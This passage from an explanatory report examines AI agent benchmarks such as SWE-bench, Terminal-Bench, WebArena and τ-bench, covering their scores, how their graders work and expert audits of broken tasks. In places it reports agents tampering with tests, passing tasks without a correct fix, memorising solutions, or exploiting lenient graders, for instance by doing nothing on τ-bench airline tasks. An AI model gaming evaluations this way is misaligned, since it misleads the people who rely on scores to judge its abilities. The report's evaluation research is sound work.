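| Pro | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | DataNorth |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise came from looser test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At its high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in a later run without the cost limit. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 percentage points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

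The highest scores also come from companies testing their own models. Scale Labs runs the models itself for its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, where the top score in October 2026 was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Claude Fable 5 was not on the leaderboard, so it can't be used to check the 80.3% Anthropic reported for that model.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and memorised solutions, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

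### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench uses tasks written by its contributors rather than old pull requests. The agent works through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has an instruction, a self-contained computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent might have to configure a server or train a small model, and the tests usually check what it has produced.

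The first version of Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks in May 2025, and version 2.0, released that November, had 89. In summer 2026, version 3.0 replaced them with 74 harder tasks in seven fields. Agents now have to produce mathematical proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores as well as code. They may use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. The grader runs in a separate environment, which makes it harder for agents to tamper with the tests.

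A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. Terminal-Bench's developers reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on 3.0. Version 4.0, the current one, followed in August 2026. The developers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours per task so that slow runs would rarely count as failures. Under the new numbering system, a change in the first number means agent developers have to rerun their agents, while a change in the second means they only have to regrade the old runs.

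The harder tasks in version 3.0 also made it easier to tell strong models apart. With the same scaffold, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 percentage points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench's developers. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were nearly tied on version 2.1 at 87.6% and 87.3%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), updated on October 1. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 57.9% on version 4.0, according to InfoQ (2026).

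OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 74.1% on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1. In June 2026, Anthropic was still reporting scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, along with 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a newer test. Because the two companies emphasise different benchmarks and versions, buyers have fewer scores they can compare directly.

### What a passing score leaves out

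An agent that passes a SWE-bench task has found the relevant code in a large project and changed it in a way that satisfies hidden tests. In everyday work, someone first has to decide what the change should do. Before an agent sees the Open Library task, people have decided when to consult Google Books, how to handle ambiguous results and what to call the main function. An engineer who made different but equally sensible decisions could fail the tests.

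The tests also do not measure whether the code will be easy to maintain. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that models tended to write short, basic repairs that ignored the project's style and existing functions. Claude 2's patches averaged 20 lines, compared with 44 in the gold patches for the same tasks. Human programmers also often improved the structure of the surrounding code, which could prevent later bugs. Today's models write much better code, but the benchmark still scores clumsy and elegant repairs the same if they pass the tests.

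Some code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified break other functions in the project. The benchmark doesn't detect this because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found these failures by running projects' full test suites on changes that had passed.

The benchmarks also leave out conversation and code review. The original contributors could ask users what they meant and revise a pull request after a maintainer commented on it, but a benchmark agent normally can do neither before the tests are run. This can make an agent look less capable than it would be at work, where one question might clear up a misunderstanding. It can also hide weaknesses, such as failing to notice that a request is ambiguous or responding badly to criticism. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical work, but its tasks also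 need clear instructions and results that a program can check.

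## What WebArena, AgentBench and other interactive benchmarks measure

SWE-bench grades agents with tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. No such tests exist for changing a flight or asking a question on a forum, so the designers of benchmarks for these tasks have to build both the environment and the grader. The best-known examples are WebArena for websites, AgentBench for a mixture of tasks, τ-bench for customer service, OSWorld for desktop computers and GAIA for research questions. Their criteria for success differ greatly, so 70% on one cannot be compared with 70% on another.

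### WebArena's copied websites

For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of websites that researchers can run on their own computers. They went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose four types of site: an online shop, a forum like Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab, and the pages that a shop's staff use to manage it. They used open-source software and data from real sites, and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia. A script returns everything to the same starting state.

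At each step, the agent receives the address of the current page, a list of open tabs and the page's contents. The contents can be a screenshot, the page's code or an accessibility tree, a shorter text version listing the buttons, links and text. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs or go to another address.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. For example, "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" becomes several tasks when the blanks are filled with different sites. Because tasks from one template are related, the 812 tasks provide less evidence about an agent than 812 unrelated ones would. Tasks from the same template can still differ in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" asks the agent to copy one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires many copies. GPT-4 completed every version of only four of the 61 templates that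 Zhou and colleagues examined.

### How WebArena grades a task

In some tasks, the agent has to find information, and the grader compares its answer with a reference answer. If the question is which customer has cancelled the most orders, the answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones". If the task is to find a customer's name and email address, the answer only has to contain both. For answers that can be phrased in many ways, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, GPT-4 judges whether the answer means the same as the reference.

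In other tasks, the agent must reach a page or change something on a site. When the task is to open the list of code changes assigned to the user, the grader checks the address of the final page. When the agent has to change a site, a program looks up the relevant content and checks it for required words.

One such task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the New York forum, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The grading program then finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", which means it is in the right forum. It also searches the post's text for "a car in NYC". The agent passes if both checks succeed.

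The program would pass "Do I need a car in NYC?" and many other wordings, whatever route the agent took to the form. It would fail "Is a car necessary in New York?", which asks the same thing, and would wrongly pass "I am selling a car in NYC". Because it checks only the latest post, it also would not detect that the agent had posted the question twice. Later audits found that WebArena's graders had both failed correct results and passed incorrect ones.

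A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the correct response to these is "N/A". The success rates in the paper imply that there are 36 such tasks, so an agent that always answered "N/A" would score about 4%.

### WebArena scores since 2023

The best agent in the original WebArena paper used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The people were five computer science graduate students, who attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template. Their instructions said that some tasks might be impossible, but the agent's did not. When GPT-4 received the same hint, it wrongly labeled 54.9% of the feasible tasks as impossible, and its score fell to 11.70%.

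The human figure of 78.24% is also not an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues attribute half of the students' failures to misread instructions and incomplete answers or actions, although *WebATLAS* (2025) treats the figure as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be done. The figure comes from only 170 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 84%.

Several newer benchmarks share WebArena's name, so the table keeps their scores separate. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 of the original tasks, and WebArena-Verified keeps all 812 but repairs faulty ones and their graders. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) is a separate benchmark with 300 new tasks. The table's post-2023 scores for the original WebArena come from *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) and from two websites that collect results, Steel.dev and Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*. The WebArena-Verified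 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026).

| Version | Date | Agent or model | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | July 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Original | January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 58.1% | Wizwand |
| Original, modified | October 2025 | Surfer 2 | 69.6% | Andreux and colleagues |
| Original | May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7% | Wizwand |
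| Original | Top of list, October 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% | Steel.dev |
| Verified | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | OpenAI |
| Verified | November 2026 | NorthCUA Pro | 73.9% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| Pro | November 2026 | Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, tied with Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | *WebArena-Pro* |

The best agents now score about as well on the original benchmark as the students did, but it is hard to say which agent is best. WebTactix completed 594 tasks, failed 205 and had 13 marked "N/A". Its score of 74.3% excludes those 13 tasks, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. Andreux and colleagues altered the benchmark's software before testing Surfer 2. Differences like these could easily account for a lead of one or two points.

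### AgentBench's eight environments

WebArena tests one kind of work in depth. For a broader comparison, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines eight text-only environments, some new and some adapted from earlier research. The last column of the table shows the average score of the 27 models tested.

| Environment | What the agent does | Measure | Test tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
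| Operating system | Answers questions or changes files through a Linux terminal | Tasks completed | 144 | 10.8 |
| Database | Finds or changes records using the query language SQL | Tasks completed | 300 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions by following links between facts | Overlap between given and correct answers | 150 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Fights a simple program with a team of four fish | 70% win rate, 30% damage done | 20 | 12.0 |
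| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot discovered | 50 | 3.5 |
| Household | Moves objects around a house described in text | Tasks completed | 50 | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | Buys a product that fits a description | How well the product matches | 200 | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next action on a saved web page | Single steps that match a person's | 177 | 11.6 |

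Some graders check results directly. For instance, if the agent has to update a database, the grader compares the resulting table with the one the correct command would produce. In the puzzles, another language model, GPT-3.5, answers the agent's questions and decides which parts of the plot the agent has discovered.

The web browsing score is the least like a success rate because it counts individual steps. It does so because even the best models of 2023 completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks. GPT-4's score of 29% therefore means it got 29% of the steps right. An agent that chose a different but equally good step would get no credit.

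### What the average means

A plain average of the eight scores would depend heavily on web shopping, where most commercial models scored around 60. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each of a model's scores by the average for that environment, then took the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) / 8

Here *s* is the model's score in an environment and *m* is the average score of the 27 models in that environment. GPT-4 scored 78.0 on household tasks, where the average was 13.0, so that environment contributed 6.0. It scored 61.1 on web shopping, where the average was 30.7, so that environment contributed only 2.0. GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average model of 2023, not that it completed 4% or 40% of the tasks.

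The method stops web shopping from dominating, but it gives great weight to the tasks the 2023 models did worst on. A gain of ten points on the lateral thinking puzzles adds 0.36 to the overall score, while the same gain on web shopping adds 0.04. A model with perfect scores everywhere would get about 10.1, and over a third of that would come from the puzzles. There is no practical reason to value puzzles so highly, and the weights reflect which models Liu and colleagues happened to test.

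The overall score can also be a poor guide to any particular job. Claude 2 came second overall with 2.49, ahead of GPT-3.5 with 2.32, because it did much better at the card game, the household tasks and the knowledge graph. But GPT-3.5 did better in five of the eight environments, including the terminal and the database, and Claude 2 scored zero on web browsing. For a company that wanted an agent for database work, only the database score was relevant. The overall score is more useful for broad comparisons, such as whether one group of models is generally better than another.

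Liu and colleagues used AgentBench mainly to compare commercial models with open ones, which anyone could download. The commercial models had an average score of 2.15, and the open models 0.51. This large gap appeared in most environments, but the open models tested all had 70 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4 scored highest in six of the eight environments.

Some of the failures came from not following instructions. Across all models, 53.3% of database attempts ended because the model wrote its request in the wrong format and had no chance to retry. The database scores therefore measured both database skill and correct formatting, and a scaffold that tolerated formatting errors might have changed them considerably. In the puzzles and the knowledge graph, most attempts ran out of turns.

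### The function-calling version

In October 2025, AgentBench's developers released a version based on function calling, the fixed format current models use to request tools. This should remove many of the earlier formatting failures. The new version also has fewer environments. Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard* lists five: household, database, knowledge graph, operating system and web shopping. Its scores are percentages, so they cannot be compared with GPT-4's 4.01 on the original version.

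The top entries on that leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, are models that researchers at Tsinghua University trained in AgentBench's environments with a method called AgentRL. The best scored 70.4%. A small model with three billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable general model, at 58.9%. These self-reported results suggest that the training is effective and that practice in these five environments can matter more to the score than general ability.

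AgentBench is now used more to study training than to compare products. In February 2026, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* used its environments to study whether agents trained on recorded runs learn the tasks or only the interface. In April 2026, the newest commercial model in the top ten of the AgentBench leaderboard was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it reported results on versions of WebArena and OSWorld to show how well the model used a computer.

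### τ-bench and its successors

In WebArena and AgentBench, the agent receives the whole request at the start. A customer service agent usually has to find out what the customer wants, then check whether the company allows it. τ-bench tests this with a simulated customer and a written policy, as in the kettle task. A real example from Yao and colleagues shows why combining the two is difficult.

The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order. Under her private instructions, if she can do only one, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent cannot see these instructions and has to learn what she wants through conversation. GPT-4 plays Mei and cannot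 see the agent's tool calls.

The agent has to look up the order, notice the restriction, find the cheapest replacements and work out both savings. To pass, it must return the water bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and make no other change to the database. Its messages must also contain the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". If it carried out the exchange instead, the final database would be wrong even if the customer seemed happy.

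The shop's software enforces some rules itself. For example, it rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the written policy. An airline agent has to work out a passenger's free bag allowance from the cabin class and membership level, and the booking tool will accept a wrong number. The benchmark can therefore test whether the agent follows rules that the software does not enforce.

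Comparing databases works only if each task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customers' instructions until they left no important choice open. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded. This makes grading fast and consistent, but it also means the simulated customer has a definite preference for every situation. Real customers may change their minds or accept an alternative that the designers did not expect.

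In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks, a higher share than of the 50 airline tasks, but it had only about a 25% chance of completing a retail task in all of eight runs. τ²-bench adds technical support for a telephone company, where the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). An agent might have to talk the customer through changing a phone setting, which tests whether it can give clear instructions as well as act. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines a simulated customer, tools and policies, for requests that involve several services and tasks such as searching, booking and cancelling.

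### OSWorld and GAIA

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can use ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 369 Ubuntu tasks involve programs such as a web browser, spreadsheet, email program and image editor. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset. Many start with files or programs already open, as if someone were partway through their work. The agent has to read a screenshot and click at exact coordinates, which text-based benchmarks do not require. The 134 grading functions check the results, such as whether the browser's Amazon cookies are gone or a spreadsheet contains the right table. Some give partial credit, and an agent can pass an impossible task by saying that it cannot be done.

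*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an assistant can find and combine information. Its 466 questions are simple for people but take several steps. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space. Other questions come with spreadsheets, images or sound recordings. The agent may use any tools, and the grader checks only whether its short final answer matches the correct one, allowing for small differences in format. Two people besides the question's writer answered each question independently to confirm that it had a single answer.

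Scores on both have risen substantially. On OSWorld, the best model in 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. By October 2025, Surfer 2 had reached 60.1% using only the mouse and keyboard, while Agent S3, which could also run code, scored 69.9%. In early 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. Backlist carries a company's statement that its system scored 83.6% on OSWorld with Claude Opus 4.7. Agents now score above the human figure, but Agent S3's result shows that a high score does not necessarily reflect skill at using a graphical interface.

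On GAIA, people answered 92% of the questions correctly in 2023, and GPT-4 answered 15% with plugins the researchers chose by hand. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 23 combinations of model and scaffold answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions correctly. That run used Claude Opus 4 and cost $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same, 64.2%, for $122.

### The designs side by side

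| Benchmark | Environment | Tasks | Grader | What counts as success | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 812 | Text matching, a language model, and checks of pages and site data | Right answer, page or change to the site | Blocked visitors, changing pages, most types of site |
| AgentBench | Eight text environments | 1,091 | Different in each environment | Anything from a finished task to one correct step | Screenshots and images |
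| τ-bench | Shop and airline databases with a simulated customer | 165 | Database comparison and text search | Right final database and required facts | Whether the agent asked for consent, real customers |
| OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop | 369 | 134 checking functions | Right files, settings or program state | Side effects that the functions do not check |
| GAIA | Live web and attached files | 466 | Near-exact text match | Right final answer | How the agent found it, actions that change a site |

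The table shows why a score on one benchmark is weak evidence about another kind of work. An agent could do well on GAIA without changing anything, or on τ-bench without using a graphical interface. GAIA scores also don't distinguish research from memory. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 without web access answered some questions for which people had needed to browse, mostly because it remembered the facts. That may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but it matters if the score is supposed to show that the agent can search.

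### Sealed copies and live websites

WebArena runs agents on sealed copies of websites that the tester controls. Two agents tested a year apart can see the same products at the same prices, so changes to the shop cannot explain a difference in their scores. The agents can also place orders, delete reviews and post messages without affecting anyone. Tests on live websites rarely allow this. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting comments and booking meetings, partly to avoid filling real sites with spam.

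A sealed copy of a website is less realistic than the live site. Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid unexpected page changes and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, but an agent at work has to deal with both. Sealed benchmarks also tend to cover few sites, because somebody has to build and maintain each one. *WebArena-Pro* expands the range to 20 applications, and results vary widely between them. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol completed 81.8% of the communication tasks but 60.4% of the productivity tasks. The overall score on any such benchmark therefore depends partly on which sites its designers chose to copy.

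Even benchmarks that use sealed copies of websites can lose tasks over time. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

Live benchmarks lose tasks much faster. WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon and Booking.com. Andreux and colleagues used only 590 because changes to the sites had made some tasks obsolete. *Web$hell* removed questions from another live benchmark, WebWalkerQA, whose pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) skipped tasks whose websites were inaccessible during the test.

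Evaluators can reasonably drop a question whose answer no longer exists, but skipping a task because its site blocks automated visitors hides a failure that a user would experience. Two studies can also report scores on the same benchmark after dropping different tasks.

Results on live websites are also harder to grade. A researcher can inspect the database of a copied shop, but not Amazon's, so a language model often judges from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. According to Steel.dev, WebVoyager's original grader agreed with people 85.3% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to separate a weak agent from a strong one, but not to rank agents that are a few points apart.

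A benchmark that uses live websites is not necessarily more difficult than one that uses copies, so a high score on it is not automatically more impressive. Surfer 2 scored 97.1% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites, and 69.6% on WebArena, which uses copies. The tasks and graders also differ, so these scores do not show that live sites are easier to use.

Some benchmarks reduce the problem without isolating agents from the live web. When an OSWorld task depends on a changing fact, such as how often other researchers have cited a paper, the grader looks up the current value at the end of the run. GAIA's questions often specify the date or version of a page, and its designers favoured sources that were likely to last. They still expected some questions to break, and suggested removing those and adding new ones each year. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025)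 points out that repeated runs can also differ because the agents retrieve live pages.

A sealed benchmark is better for comparing two agents or measuring progress over several years. A live benchmark gives better evidence of whether an agent can handle the current web, provided that researchers test the agents at about the same time, on the same tasks, and count blocked visits as failures.

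## Expert audits of tasks and graders

Sealed websites and clean resets do not fix a faulty task. In an expert audit, people who know the field read a task's instructions, grader and reference solution, often with failed runs, to decide whether the grader would reject good work or accept bad work. Auditors have found serious faults in many of the benchmarks described so far, but they disagree about how common the faults are, even when they review the same benchmark.

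### Correct repairs that SWE-bench Verified rejects

In February 2026, OpenAI investigated why the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, it selected 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or human engineer.

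The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. In one example, a user of Pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it, asked for the diagrams to show type hints. These are notes in the code saying, for instance, that a value should be text. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. If an agent displays the type hints correctly but calls its function something else, Python cannot load the test file and every test in it fails.

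Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour that the description did not request. One example is a task involving SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division. The task description covers only one bug, in which the function omits zero when zero is a valid answer. The original pull request also fixed two other reported problems, and its tests check all three fixes. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had miscellaneous faults.

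The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. o3's success shows that the tests for those tasks accept at least one solution, but they could still be too lenient.

If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized the original fix. OpenAI had already suspected memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

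All 82 tasks had also passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each task. Even careful reviewers can miss a fault that becomes obvious once a strong model's correct fix fails the tests.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implies that about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

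| | Brand and Denain, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of interest | 85 that five leading agents all failed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently |
| Tasks reviewed | 40 | 138 |
| Judged flawed | 14 (35%) | 82 (59%) |
| Share of all 500 | 5–10%, by extrapolation | At least 16%, by count |

The two estimates differ partly because OpenAI started with more tasks. If Brand and Denain's rate of 35% applied to OpenAI's 138 tasks, about 48 would be flawed, or 10% of the benchmark. The rest of the gap exists because OpenAI's reviewers found faults at a higher rate, which chance is unlikely to explain. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 35% would run from about 22% to 50%.

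The definitions also differ. Brand and Denain deliberately counted borderline cases to estimate an upper bound, which should have made their figure higher. For example, they called one task flawed because its issue reports that a program mishandles negative hours, while its tests also check negative minutes, although a careful programmer would probably have fixed both. The number of reviewers may matter more, since six engineers are likely to notice faults that one or two people miss. OpenAI's count is better supported because the company reviewed every task in its group and rechecked each reported fault.

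### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter processed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests, search the project's code and study how earlier attempts had failed. Access to the code helped them tell truly incomplete task descriptions from ones whose gaps a programmer could fill by reading nearby files. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

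In the other review, five engineers examined each flagged task. They had to form their own opinion from the description, tests and gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the instructions do not mention, as in the Pylint example.
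- **Underspecified prompts** leave out behaviour that the tests require and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library in which the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

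The engineers' judgments about what was wrong overlapped with those from the agent-assisted review in 74% of the cases categorized in that review. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. They were also more likely to find several faults in the same task.

OpenAI's estimate could be too low or too high. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit would miss any faults there. OpenAI also does not describe mixing in sound tasks to measure how often engineers call them broken. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common label. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have been more inclined to find fault with tasks that had already been flagged.

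OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It blamed many of the benchmark's faults on the use of old pull requests, because programmers had written their tests to check one specific change rather than every reasonable solution. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Strict tests and lenient tests

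*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had warned about the benchmark months earlier, the day after OpenAI recommended it. The post describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that used Claude to analyse the tests. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could leave out the main change and still pass.

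The post also describes a test that requires a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, has an "is not one of" rule. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test expects "false". The original programmers made this mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark copied the uncorrected test.

The way auditors choose tasks affects which faults they find. In February, OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct work but tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because agents usually pass those tasks. The fault rate among failed tasks also overstates the rate in the whole benchmark, as the difference between 59.4% and 16% shows. A random sample avoids both problems, although reviewers then spend much of their time on sound tasks. The LessWrong audit relied heavily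 on one model's reading of the tests, so it is better evidence that lenient tests exist than of how common they are.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the checklist for task and outcome validity, cite other research that supports the concern about lenient tests. Yu and colleagues found that in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, agents had passed without producing a correct fix. Correcting such errors changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions.

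### What 80.3% implies if 30% of tasks are broken

The top reported score on SWE-bench Pro before the audit was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that is about 219 tasks, which leaves 512 sound ones. An agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The agent that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 75 broken tasks.

The agent's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. It would be 72% if the agent passed all 219 broken tasks and 368 of the 512 sound ones, and 100% if it passed every sound task and 75 broken ones. So the audit does not show whether 80.3% is too high or too low. Calculating a corrected score would require knowing which tasks are broken and which of those the agent passed.

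Lenient tests cannot explain all the passes on broken tasks. The agent passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers counted as broken, but the engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. Even if the agent passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault was something else, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the original fix or found the solution during the run.

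Comparisons between agents are also uncertain. A lead of five percentage points is about 37 tasks, far fewer than the number of broken ones. An agent could gain that lead by guessing or remembering more of the hidden details, without being better at programming.

### Scale AI's response

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, responded in October 2026 by revising the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a paper from Scale and Reflection AI, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) accept that faults in the tasks caused many failures of strong agents. They cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it, but their own count is higher. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

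Of the 480 tasks, 212 (29% of the benchmark) have faulty instructions or tests, which are the kinds of fault OpenAI was counting. Most of the rest had faults only in the grading software or environment. For 223 of these, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. For example, many of the original scripts ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted towards the score. Another 21 tasks had minor rewording or were removed although no reported fault held up.

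| Review of the 731 public tasks | What it counts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter | Possibly faulty | 286 | 39% |
| OpenAI's agent-assisted review | Broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken | 249 | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues, automated audit | Sent to engineers for revision | 387 | 53% |
| Dan and colleagues, final total | Repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |
| Dan and colleagues, part of that total | Faulty instructions or tests | 212 | 29% |

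The 29% is close to OpenAI's 30%, but the categories differ. Dan and colleagues counted 22 tasks in which the instructions gave away part of the solution, a fault not among OpenAI's four groups. They also made many small additions to instructions, some of which may have corrected omissions that OpenAI's reviewers considered harmless. The largest group was 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions did not state. In one, the instructions told the agent to use a folder's name for an app. Two of the four agent setups tested did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

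The paper also describes two audits that used language models and flagged 200 tasks after an earlier round of repairs. Scale had 23 engineers review every flag, which took 404 hours including corrections. They decided that the reported fault was not real in 45 tasks. More than half of these false alarms were claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Language models can therefore narrow the search for faults, but a count of their unreviewed flags would have been too high.

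Some faults become apparent only when the tests run, so a reviewer reading only the instructions would have no reason to suspect them. In one task, the test computer lacked required security software, so a test did not run and the grader counted it as a failure. In 16 other tasks, the grader required every test in a file to pass, including tests unrelated to the task, so it could reject a correct fix because an unrelated test failed by chance.

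### The checklist study of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues looked at a wider range of benchmarks in 2025. Their checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Its items include whether an agent can reach the correct answers, whether anything left over from one run can affect the next, and whether a grader accepts different wordings of an answer. A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies.

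"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" introduces a checklist for auditing agent benchmarks and applies it to ten open ones, including SWE-bench Verified, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Where the checklist revealed a new problem, the researchers ran experiments to estimate its effect.

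| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent can pass by doing nothing or by printing the whole database | 40% for an agent with no relevant skill |
| WebArena | The graders accept some wrong or empty answers | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
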